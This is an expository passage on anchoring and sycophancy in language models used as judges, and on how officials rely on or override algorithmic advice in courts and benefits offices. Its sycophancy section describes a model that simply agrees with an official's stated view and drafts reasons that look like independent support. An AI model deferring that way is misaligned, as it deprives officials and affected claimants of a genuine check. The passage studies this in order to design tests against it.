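Agencies can also use a language model to check drafts or review decisions, and the file then often contains the earlier verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how an earlier score affects the grades that eight models gave 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the text and the grading rules. Others also described the text as a revision and gave a score for an earlier attempt. The researchers had picked that score at random between 0 and 3.99.

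The added lines lowered the average grade in seven of the eight models by more than chance would explain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while those of two Llama models hardly changed. The share of texts that reached the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

One part of this study shows a weakness in the anchoring index. When GPT-4.1 graded a particular summary, its grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, an index close to the burglary model's 0.30. When the researchers added a warning to disregard earlier scores, the index fell to almost zero. But any earlier score, high or low, still lowered the grade by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. A tester who compared only high and low anchors would conclude that the warning worked. The court in the burglary example therefore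 needs a third copy of the file with no request.

Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work at the messaging company Infobip, also used 441 of the company's messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. On the other 219 messages, including a false label in the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

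An agency asks for a second check to catch errors in the first, and a model that leans towards the first verdict will miss many of them. Giving weight to the earlier label is reasonable when the task is to make a single best guess, since such a label is usually evidence and the model had no way to detect that this one was false.

The warning did work with these messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the false label. Asking for step-by-step analysis did not clearly help. Huang and colleagues also got mixed results from instructions against bias, which made the order of options matter much less but lowered accuracy on judgement tasks such as anchoring by 4.4%. An office can't assume that an instruction that works on one task will work on another. Removing the earlier verdict from the prompt is safer, and it loses nothing useful when the checker doesn't need that verdict.

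### Whether stronger models anchor less

Researchers disagree about whether anchoring will fade as models improve. Jhang (2026) describes evidence on both sides in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Yiming Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues found less in reasoning models that negotiated prices. However, Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models and that instructions to ignore the anchor did little to reduce it.

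Jhang's own experiments include some of the newest models, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They had to estimate factual quantities after seeing a number 1.5 times too high or too low. In one condition the prompt attributed the number to a random generator, and in another to a reliable source. Because the quantities differed so much in size, Jhang used logarithms, which compare ratios instead of differences. For the burglary file, that version of the index would be

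$$\frac{\ln 30 - \ln 18}{\ln 60 - \ln 20} \approx 0.46$$

instead of 0.30, so nobody should compare indices from different studies without checking the formula.

When the anchors were random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices on average, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, so its answers followed the anchor almost completely. But GPT-6.1 Sol could answer so many of the questions from memory that Jhang dropped its anchoring results from the formal tests. A model can't recall the right sentence for a new burglary case, so the small indices may not carry over to sentencing.

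That difference may explain much of the conflict. Kraishan's scenarios and the texts graded in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues required judgement, and on those tasks neither more reasoning nor greater model size reliably reduced anchoring. Among the three Llama models that graded texts, the mid-sized one anchored least, followed by the largest and then the smallest. It is reasonable to expect stronger models to anchor less on facts they know, but a court should not count on the same improvement in sentencing.

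Some designers ask a model for several estimates and average them, hoping that its errors will cancel out. Jhang tested this by asking models for five estimates with weights. Qwen3-8B's index fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang planned 45 tests across several biases and set in advance the smallest effect worth caring about. Only one test showed an effect clearly larger than that, and the effect was harmful. After being told that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b should have put its probability at 100%, but its error was 10.7 percentage points larger when it gave five estimates than when it gave one.

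A follow-up experiment measured the effect of asking a model for weights separately from the effect of using them to average its estimates. Asking for weights increased the error on probability problems by 2.75 points, while using them changed it by only about 0.05 points. The error rose because the longer request made the estimates themselves worse, so an office that wants several opinions from a model should test the whole prompt and not just the method of averaging.

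### When the official states a view first

When an official writes "I am inclined to refuse this claim, please draft the reasons", a sycophantic model can simply agree with her and produce a polished draft that looks like independent support. To test for sycophancy, the office needs files with known right answers and three versions of each: one that states no view, one in which the official favours granting the claim, and one in which she favours refusing it.

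Overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose an official's first view is right on 80 of 100 claims and wrong on 20. Without seeing her view, the model is right on 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20. With her view in the prompt, it is right on 76 and 10:

| | Official's view right (80) | Official's view wrong (20) | Model right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| View hidden | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| View shown | 76 | 10 | 86 |

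The model seems to improve from 80 to 86, but it now contradicts only 10 of her 20 mistakes instead of 16, which makes it a worse check on her judgement. The office should therefore report accuracy separately for claims on which the official was wrong. The nearest real measurement of this kind is Infobip's test with mislabelled messages, in which the correction rate fell by about half. The wrong verdict in that test came from a machine, however, and a user's opinion could have a weaker or stronger effect.

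A user's reasoning can also affect a model when the user states no conclusion. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested eight older models by placing a message before the question. Some messages were neutral, and others expressed one of nine human biases. Even a neutral message increased measured bias in seven of the eight models. A biased message added no further bias in most of them, and in five it reduced bias slightly compared with the neutral one, perhaps because the models detected the flawed reasoning and shifted away from it. The messages did not pass on their particular bias either. For example, a message that showed anchoring was not especially likely to make the model anchor.

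These results do not rule out sycophancy, because the messages conveyed a way of thinking rather than a preferred answer. They are useful because they show that a model can behave differently in a conversation than when it is asked a single question. If caseworkers will chat with the system before asking for a recommendation, the test should include a similar chat.

### Familiar puzzles and an agency's own files

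Classic psychology puzzles are poor tests of a language model because the model probably learned from textbooks and articles that contain the puzzles and their solutions. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* with Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Jev solved the bat-and-ball puzzle in all 500 attempts, while most of the Florida judges got it wrong.

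The researchers also gave Jev a well-known problem that tests the conjunction rule. Under this rule, for example, a person cannot be more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all. Jev chose correctly in all 500 attempts at the original problem but wrongly in all 500 attempts at an adapted version, with an average confidence of about 95% in its wrong answers. In 30 further scenarios, it broke the rule 54% of the time, always succeeding on eleven and always failing on nine. Testing only the original problem would have missed these errors, though the contrast doesn't prove that Jev had memorised it.

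Jev was also tested on a version of the dice experiment on sentencing. Its average proposed sentence for a shoplifter was 6.25 months when the prompt mentioned a roll of 3 and 6.55 months when it mentioned a 9, an index of 0.05. The legal professionals in the original experiment had an index of 0.42. Jev looks much more resistant, but the comparison is imperfect because its options ran from 3 to 9 months and it spread its probabilities widely across them, which pulls any average towards the middle of the scale.

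The probabilities a model gives its options can reveal effects that don't show in its final choices. In a classic choice between a certain and a risky option, describing the outcomes as losses rather than gains hardly changed what Jev chose, but raised the probability it gave the risky option by about 34 percentage points. This would matter to a benefits office that lets a system approve claims when it is at least 80% confident and sends the rest to an official. If a change in wording lowered the system's confidence in approving a claim from 83% to 77%, the claim would go to an official, even though the system still favored approval.

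An agency's own closed files avoid the familiarity problem if nobody has published them. The tester should choose a varied set, say 40, of the kinds of case the system will handle, and remove the decision and anything that gives it away. Each file needs a plain version, versions with a high and a low anchor, versions in which the official favours each outcome, and one with the options reversed. Six versions of 40 files, with ten runs each, come to 2,400 calls. The tester should set the largest acceptable shift before seeing any results, and hold some files back in case the developer adjusts the prompt to pass the test.

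The agency should give the same altered files to some of its officials. A model's index of 0.20 is a reason for concern if the officials' index is 0.05, but may be an improvement if theirs is 0.40. The agency should also score the model's answers to the plain versions against the right answers, where these exist, because a model that proposed 24 months for every burglary would pass all the paired tests. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues, much as Gigerenzer does about people, that some biases work well in practice and that removing them need not improve decisions.

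## How officials respond to a machine's advice

A court that has tested a model knows what advice its judges will get, but not how they will respond to it. One judge may accept a risk score without opening the file. Another may ignore every score because one was badly wrong last month. A third may mention the score only when it supports a decision she has already made. Psychologists have studied all three habits, mostly outside courts and government offices.

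### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite available evidence against it, or missing a problem the machine fails to flag even though other evidence shows it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in a simulated cockpit (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them when something needed attention, while others monitored the instruments themselves. The computer was highly reliable but gave no prompt for a few events. Students without the computer responded to 97% of those events, and students with it to only 59%. Many students also followed a wrong recommendation from the computer when the instruments contradicted it, although they knew from training that the instruments were always right.

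Researchers call the missed events omission errors and the wrong actions commission errors. One explanation is limited attention, since people check the instruments less when a computer is also monitoring them. People may also trust the machine more than themselves, and so disregard a contradictory reading they have seen. A benefits office can look in its access logs for signs of either problem. Caseworkers who follow a fraud alert without opening the family's documents have an attention problem, while those who read the documents and still follow a wrong alert may trust it too much.

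Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit, discounting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and paid them for accuracy. Participants chose whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Those who had first watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

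*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. Participants estimated a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured the influence of the advice as

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 70 kg, receives the advice "80 kg" and settles on 74 kg has moved 4 of the 10 kg towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. Participants gave the same number more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

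The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most were comparing it with strangers. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professional forecasters in national security also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A judge who has used a risk score for a year has seen it fail and has her own opinion of each defendant, so her position is closer to that of Dietvorst's participants.

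Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what the official already believes, including stereotypes. The Danish politicians did something similar when they misread figures that went against their views. A caseworker who suspects a family of fraud may treat a high score as proof, then dismiss an equally high score for a family that seems respectable. She follows half of the high scores, which looks like healthy scepticism, so the bias is visible only if someone checks which scores she follows.

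### Why the agreement rate misleads

The number that an office can most easily collect is how often its officials do what the system recommends. Suppose that the system is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and that two offices each follow it in 800 cases:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 720 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 80% | 720 + 120 = 840 |
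| Office B | 640 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 80% | 640 + 40 = 680 |

Underreliance is the share of right advice that officials reject, and overreliance is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Office A has an underreliance rate of 10% and an overreliance rate of 40%, and its officials do better than the system would have done alone. Office B has rates of 20% and 80%, and its officials do worse than the system would have. They follow 80% of the advice whether it is right or wrong, so they are no better at choosing which advice to reject than if they chose at random.

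If $a$ is the share of advice that is right, $u$ is underreliance and $o$ is overreliance, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

Officials improve on the system only if they catch more wrong advice than they reject right advice, or $(1-a)(1-o) > a\,u$. Office A catches 120 wrong recommendations and rejects 80 right ones. If the office buys a better system, which is right in 950 cases, and its officials keep the same habits, they will catch 30 wrong recommendations and reject 95 right ones. Their overrides, which raised accuracy with the old system, will then lower it from the new system's 95% to 88.5%.

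These rates still don't measure how much the advice changed anyone's mind. For that, the office needs test cases with known answers, and it needs each official's decision before and after seeing the advice. Suppose that officials are right about 700 of 1,000 cases at first and that the cases fall into these groups:

| First decision | Advice | Cases | What officials do next | Correct in the end |
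|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 | Keep their decision | 600 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | Change it in 120 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | Change it in 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | Keep their decision | 0 |

Officials followed 140 of the 200 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 70%, but in 100 of those cases they would have made the same mistake without the system. The advice caused the other 40 errors and corrected 120, so accuracy rose from 70% to 78%. An office that records only final decisions can't tell which errors the system caused and which it failed to prevent.

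### Experiments with civil servants and cadets

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. In the first experiment, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers concluded that they had found no automation bias.

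That conclusion depends on comparing a machine with a person. If participants had followed wrong predictions from both sources 70% of the time, the experiment would have given the same result. The result is evidence against special deference to machines, but a benefits office also needs to know whether its caseworkers would make more mistakes with the system than with no advice.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and they were this selective whether the prediction came from a person or a machine.

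In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination by algorithms. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Training or the habits of the job could also explain why the results differed from those of the second experiment. If the scandal does explain the difference, selective adherence may return as memories fade.

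*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had at most ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

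In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right, when nobody could make that mistake. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

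Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, but their counts suggest otherwise. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so a figure of 44.4% would mean that cadets kept their first answer in almost nine out of ten trials with correct advice. Many presumably had no reason to change because their first answer was already correct. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their first answers.

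The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, although its cause is uncertain. Cadets at West Point learn about AI and its use in war, but they were also better at the task. They answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, compared with 52% for the public. With two options to choose from, the public did barely better than guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

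Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The public hardly reacted to this description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' reaction as a sign of well-placed trust. It probably would be outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The cadets were trusting a claim they couldn't check, as officials often do when they read a vendor's accuracy figures.

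### Child welfare screeners and wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed child protection workers false risk scores, which nobody could ethically do on purpose. Workers at the county's hotline decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. When the model gave a child a high risk of later removal from home, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. The fault filled some of the model's inputs with zeros. Most scores remained close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

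The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct scores warranted the mandatory label. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

The workers were better at noticing risk that the score had missed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices. The agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band. This evidence matters because the difference in investigation rates alone would show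 only that the workers agreed with the model's corrected score.

The results for scores that were too high are harder to interpret. A call can justify an investigation whatever its score, so the 57% is not an overreliance rate. But the difference between 57% and 66% is small, and outside the highest band De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that workers corrected for scores that were too high. If this pattern holds generally, human checking is better at protecting children from missed dangers than at protecting families from needless investigations.

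The workers may never have noticed anything wrong with the software. They had heard the call, could look up the correct information in the family's records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. A worker who kept relying on the call and the records, and gave the score only some weight, would have corrected many errors without knowing it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's arrival, who have never made the decision without a score, would do as well.

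### Judges who override the algorithm

Overriding wrong scores helped in Allegheny County, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that most overrides by bail judges in a large American city did harm. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

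A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm when it released the same share of defendants as she did, as in the New York study, and used the roughly random assignment of cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so a judge can't easily defend a bad override by claiming another aim.

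On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues reported that nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random, much like the officials in Office B. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm and also reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. The weaker judges widened that gap, so concern for racial fairness does not explain their results.

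Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the algorithm at similar rates. They differed in how they used information unavailable to the algorithm. The researchers trained a model to copy each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they were picking up useful information at the hearing, the $U$ of the bail notation. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as the New York judges had.

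After a hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones mentioned drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The two groups had similar years of experience and political leanings, but the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

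When they overrode the tool, the judges seem to have overestimated their ability to spot exceptions, as Meehl warned with his broken-leg example. Algorithm aversion alone doesn't explain these overrides, because the judges accepted 88% of the recommendations to release and nothing in the data indicates that they disliked machines. Whether overriding helps or hurts also depends on the tool. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges on their own misclassified fewer people than the recommendations did, so overriding more often could have helped there.

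### Advice that changes what a mistake costs

A recommendation can change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tests this using a change in Kentucky law. Court staff there were already telling judges by phone whether a points formula rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The formula stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Release without money bail still rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

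Albright then compared defendants close to the cut-off. Those with 13 points counted as moderate risk and got the recommendation, while those with 14 counted as high risk and got none. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants with 13 points without money bail than those with 14. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because the risk labels differed and more people above the cut-off had felony convictions. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, or about 40% of the 16% rate at which judges released defendants with 14 points without money bail.

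However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation does not, so any growth in the gap there must come from judges who had started to use the label. The gap grew by 2.0 points to 9.9, which suggests that judges had already used the label in about 80% of cases. At the higher cut-off, the label can then account for at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, and the fifth of cases in which judges started to use it can account for about 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation's own effect was therefore between roughly 30% and 40%.

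The most persuasive evidence, which does not need this correction, comes from defendants who faced only minor charges and had none of the formula's risk factors, so any judge could see that they were low risk. Their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation can reduce the blame a judge faces. If a judge releases someone who commits a crime, she can say that she followed the state's recommendation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame may then go to the legislature. The earlier judge considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful detention, so her detention threshold is 20%. If the recommendation makes a wrongful release half as bad for her, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. She would then release a defendant at 30% risk whom she would previously have detained,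 even though her estimate of the risk has not changed.

Blame could explain the data, but so could other factors. Judges may have felt a duty to respect a recommendation that elected lawmakers had written. They also had to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Blame also does not easily explain why Angelova's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, since releasing someone against such a recommendation exposes a judge to the most blame.

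Whatever the cause, the effect gives great power to the person who sets the cut-off. In Kentucky, 90% of defendants got the recommendation because they were at low or moderate risk, although judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail. With the same formula, a cut-off of 4 points rather than 14 would have matched existing practice. Albright also cites evidence from American immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release, but the risk predictions changed at the same time.

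A risk score without a recommendation can also change how people weigh risk against other aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,140 lay participants made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government home improvement loans. In the bail task, participants who saw a score became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, scores made people more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. The participants' predictions improved, but the change in how they weighed risk counteracted the benefit, so measuring only predictive accuracy would have made the scores look successful.

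Judges can also give the score less weight because they have other aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied felony sentencing in Virginia. After judges began to see the scores, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who get high scores since young people reoffend more. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. These overrides look like errors if the only goal is to reduce crime, but the judges may have been applying a principle that the tool left out.

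*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) found a clearer change in a large Texas county. After the county adopted a risk score, judges released more people without requiring money bail, and pretrial detention fell, mainly among poorer defendants. Violent crime by released defendants did not rise, but there were signs of a small increase in non-violent offences.

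De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode ratings of low and moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, and both patterns widened the racial gap. These findings are consistent with selective adherence, but they are weaker evidence than the Dutch experiment because court records may omit differences between cases that an experimenter would have held constant.

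### Why the studies seem to conflict

Reviews of research on decision aids warn that people trust machines too much, while the court studies describe judges who constantly override the machine's advice. Some of the conflict arises because the studies cover different tasks. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a careful person could find the right answer at the time. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model is often visibly wrong. Bail decisions rely on forecasts of this kind, so frequent overrides should not be surprising. Overreliance is the greater worry with a system that checks whether a benefit claim contains the required documents, because an official could check the answer at the time.

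The same court can also rely too much on an algorithm's advice in some cases and too little in others. How often a judge overrides the advice doesn't show whether she catches its errors or relies on it too much. Hemmer and colleagues (2021) found 53 articles that reported how people, an algorithm, and people with the algorithm's help did on the same task. People with help did best in only 16 of them. That result is compatible with too much reliance, too little, or both, so a designer needs to know what affects how much officials in a particular office rely on the advice.

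Expertise seems to help when it gives people their own way of checking the advice. The Allegheny workers knew how to read a family's records, and the cadets could recognise an aircraft. Seniority alone is a poor guide to who will use advice well. Angelova's better and worse judges had similar experience, and the security professionals in Logg's study lost accuracy by relying too much on their own judgment. An office can test its officials by giving them cases with known answers and checking how often each one catches wrong advice.

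The evidence on workload comes mainly from other fields. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on decision aids. None of the studies of officials described here varied workload at random. In the harder rounds, Kahn and colleagues gave cadets less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so their design cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. It is reasonable to expect a caseworker with forty files a day to check fewer recommendations than one with ten, but these studies cannot be used to estimate the difference.

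Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate help than with help whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still lead to fewer wrong decisions, even if officials follow its wrong advice more often. Suppose a system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and officials follow 40% of its wrong advice. They make 80 wrong decisions by following it. If a better system is right in 950 cases and officials follow 80% of its wrong advice, they make 40. However, the remaining errors may be harder to catch, and officials who rarely see errors get little practice at catching them.

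Accountability can make people more or less likely to follow a machine's advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to answer for their performance showed less automation bias, whereas in Kentucky the prospect of blame seems to have made judges follow recommendations more. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on what people have to answer for. Officials have a reason to check the advice if they must justify the accuracy of their decisions, but a reason to follow it if they must justify every departure from it. Managers who review only overrides therefore encourage officials to agree with the machine, even without asking them to.

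Fluency is the least studied of these influences on officials. The judges and screeners saw scores, labels or one-line recommendations, and a bare number gives a reader few reasons to change her mind. A language model can write a page of fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were answering test questions rather than deciding claims. Still, a benefits office that has measured how its caseworkers use a risk score should measure again before replacing the score with a written draft, because caseworkers may over-rely on the draft more than they did on the score.

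## Choosing when and how the advice is shown

A bail judge can see the risk score before she opens the file or after she has written down her own view. Her screen can display a number, a recommendation or a page of reasons. Each of these choices can affect how much of the model's wrong advice she follows and how much of its right advice she rejects, even though the model stays the same.

### Before or after the official's own judgement

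An official who sees the advice before making her own decision may anchor on it. If she has to decide first, she forms her own view, and the office gets a record of first decisions, which it needs to tell which errors the advice caused.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion. Researchers call these three requirements cognitive forcing functions, because they push people to think before they accept an answer.

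When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing device. The first group picked the right ingredient 8% of the time and the second group 27%. Participants without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the devices prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy.

Across all questions, however, the two groups did about equally well, answering 56% and 57% correctly. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these figures imply that the forcing devices lowered people's accuracy on that three quarters from about 72% to 67%. An office therefore gains from such a device mainly where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. The three devices did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't help an office choose between them.

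Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. An office that chose a design by surveying its staff might pick the one that makes them least likely to notice the system's mistakes.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen from the start. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), experts who had been right alone were wrong after seeing wrong advice, while right advice corrected an expert's mistake in 29.

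Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Estimates can move closer to the truth in most cases and still cross a decision threshold in the wrong direction in a few, so an office that uses a threshold should count wrong decisions as well as measure average error.

The 7% may overstate the harm, because experts' assessments vary from one occasion to the next and no group repeated the task without the AI. But it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often experts yielded to the AI when its advice was wrong. A ten-second countdown on half of the images did not change the 7% figure. It made the experts rely more on the AI, and the average error in the overturned cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points, but each condition had only 19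 such cases, so this is weak evidence that the countdown made those errors larger.

Asking officials to decide before they see the advice fails if they treat that first decision as a formality. The office can check for this by randomly choosing some files to come without advice and telling officials in advance which ones they are. If officials' first decisions are less accurate on the files where they expect advice, they are probably putting less effort into those files.

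### Keeping the two judgements apart

An office can also avoid showing the official any advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice. If people are right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_A$, and their mistakes are independent, then

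$$\text{accuracy} = p_H\,p_A + p_H\big[p_H(1-p_A) + (1-p_H)\,p_A\big]$$

In the earlier bail example, the judge was right in 65 of 100 cases and the tool in 70. They would both be right in 45.5 cases and disagree in 44. A second judge who was right 65% of the time would settle 28.6 of those 44 correctly, bringing the total to about 74 correct decisions, more than the first judge or the tool alone.

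Real mistakes are not independent, since some cases mislead everyone. Berger and colleagues therefore simulated the method with more than 41,000 real judgements from ten datasets, including one on rearrest. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The method was worse at stopping wrong advice, which the second person rejected in 47% of disagreements. People who had already given the right answer kept that answer 80% of the time when shown wrong advice. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

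It therefore suits tasks on which the AI is usually right. It costs more, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. It is unsuitable where people do little better than chance, as when they tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Since the second person's skill matters greatly, an office could reserve this role for its best officials.

In the simulation, nobody knew that they were breaking a tie. An official who receives only disputed files will know this, and may guess the AI's advice. The office should mix in some undisputed files. It should also use cases with known answers to check that the second official is right clearly more than half the time.

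### Shown to everyone or only on request

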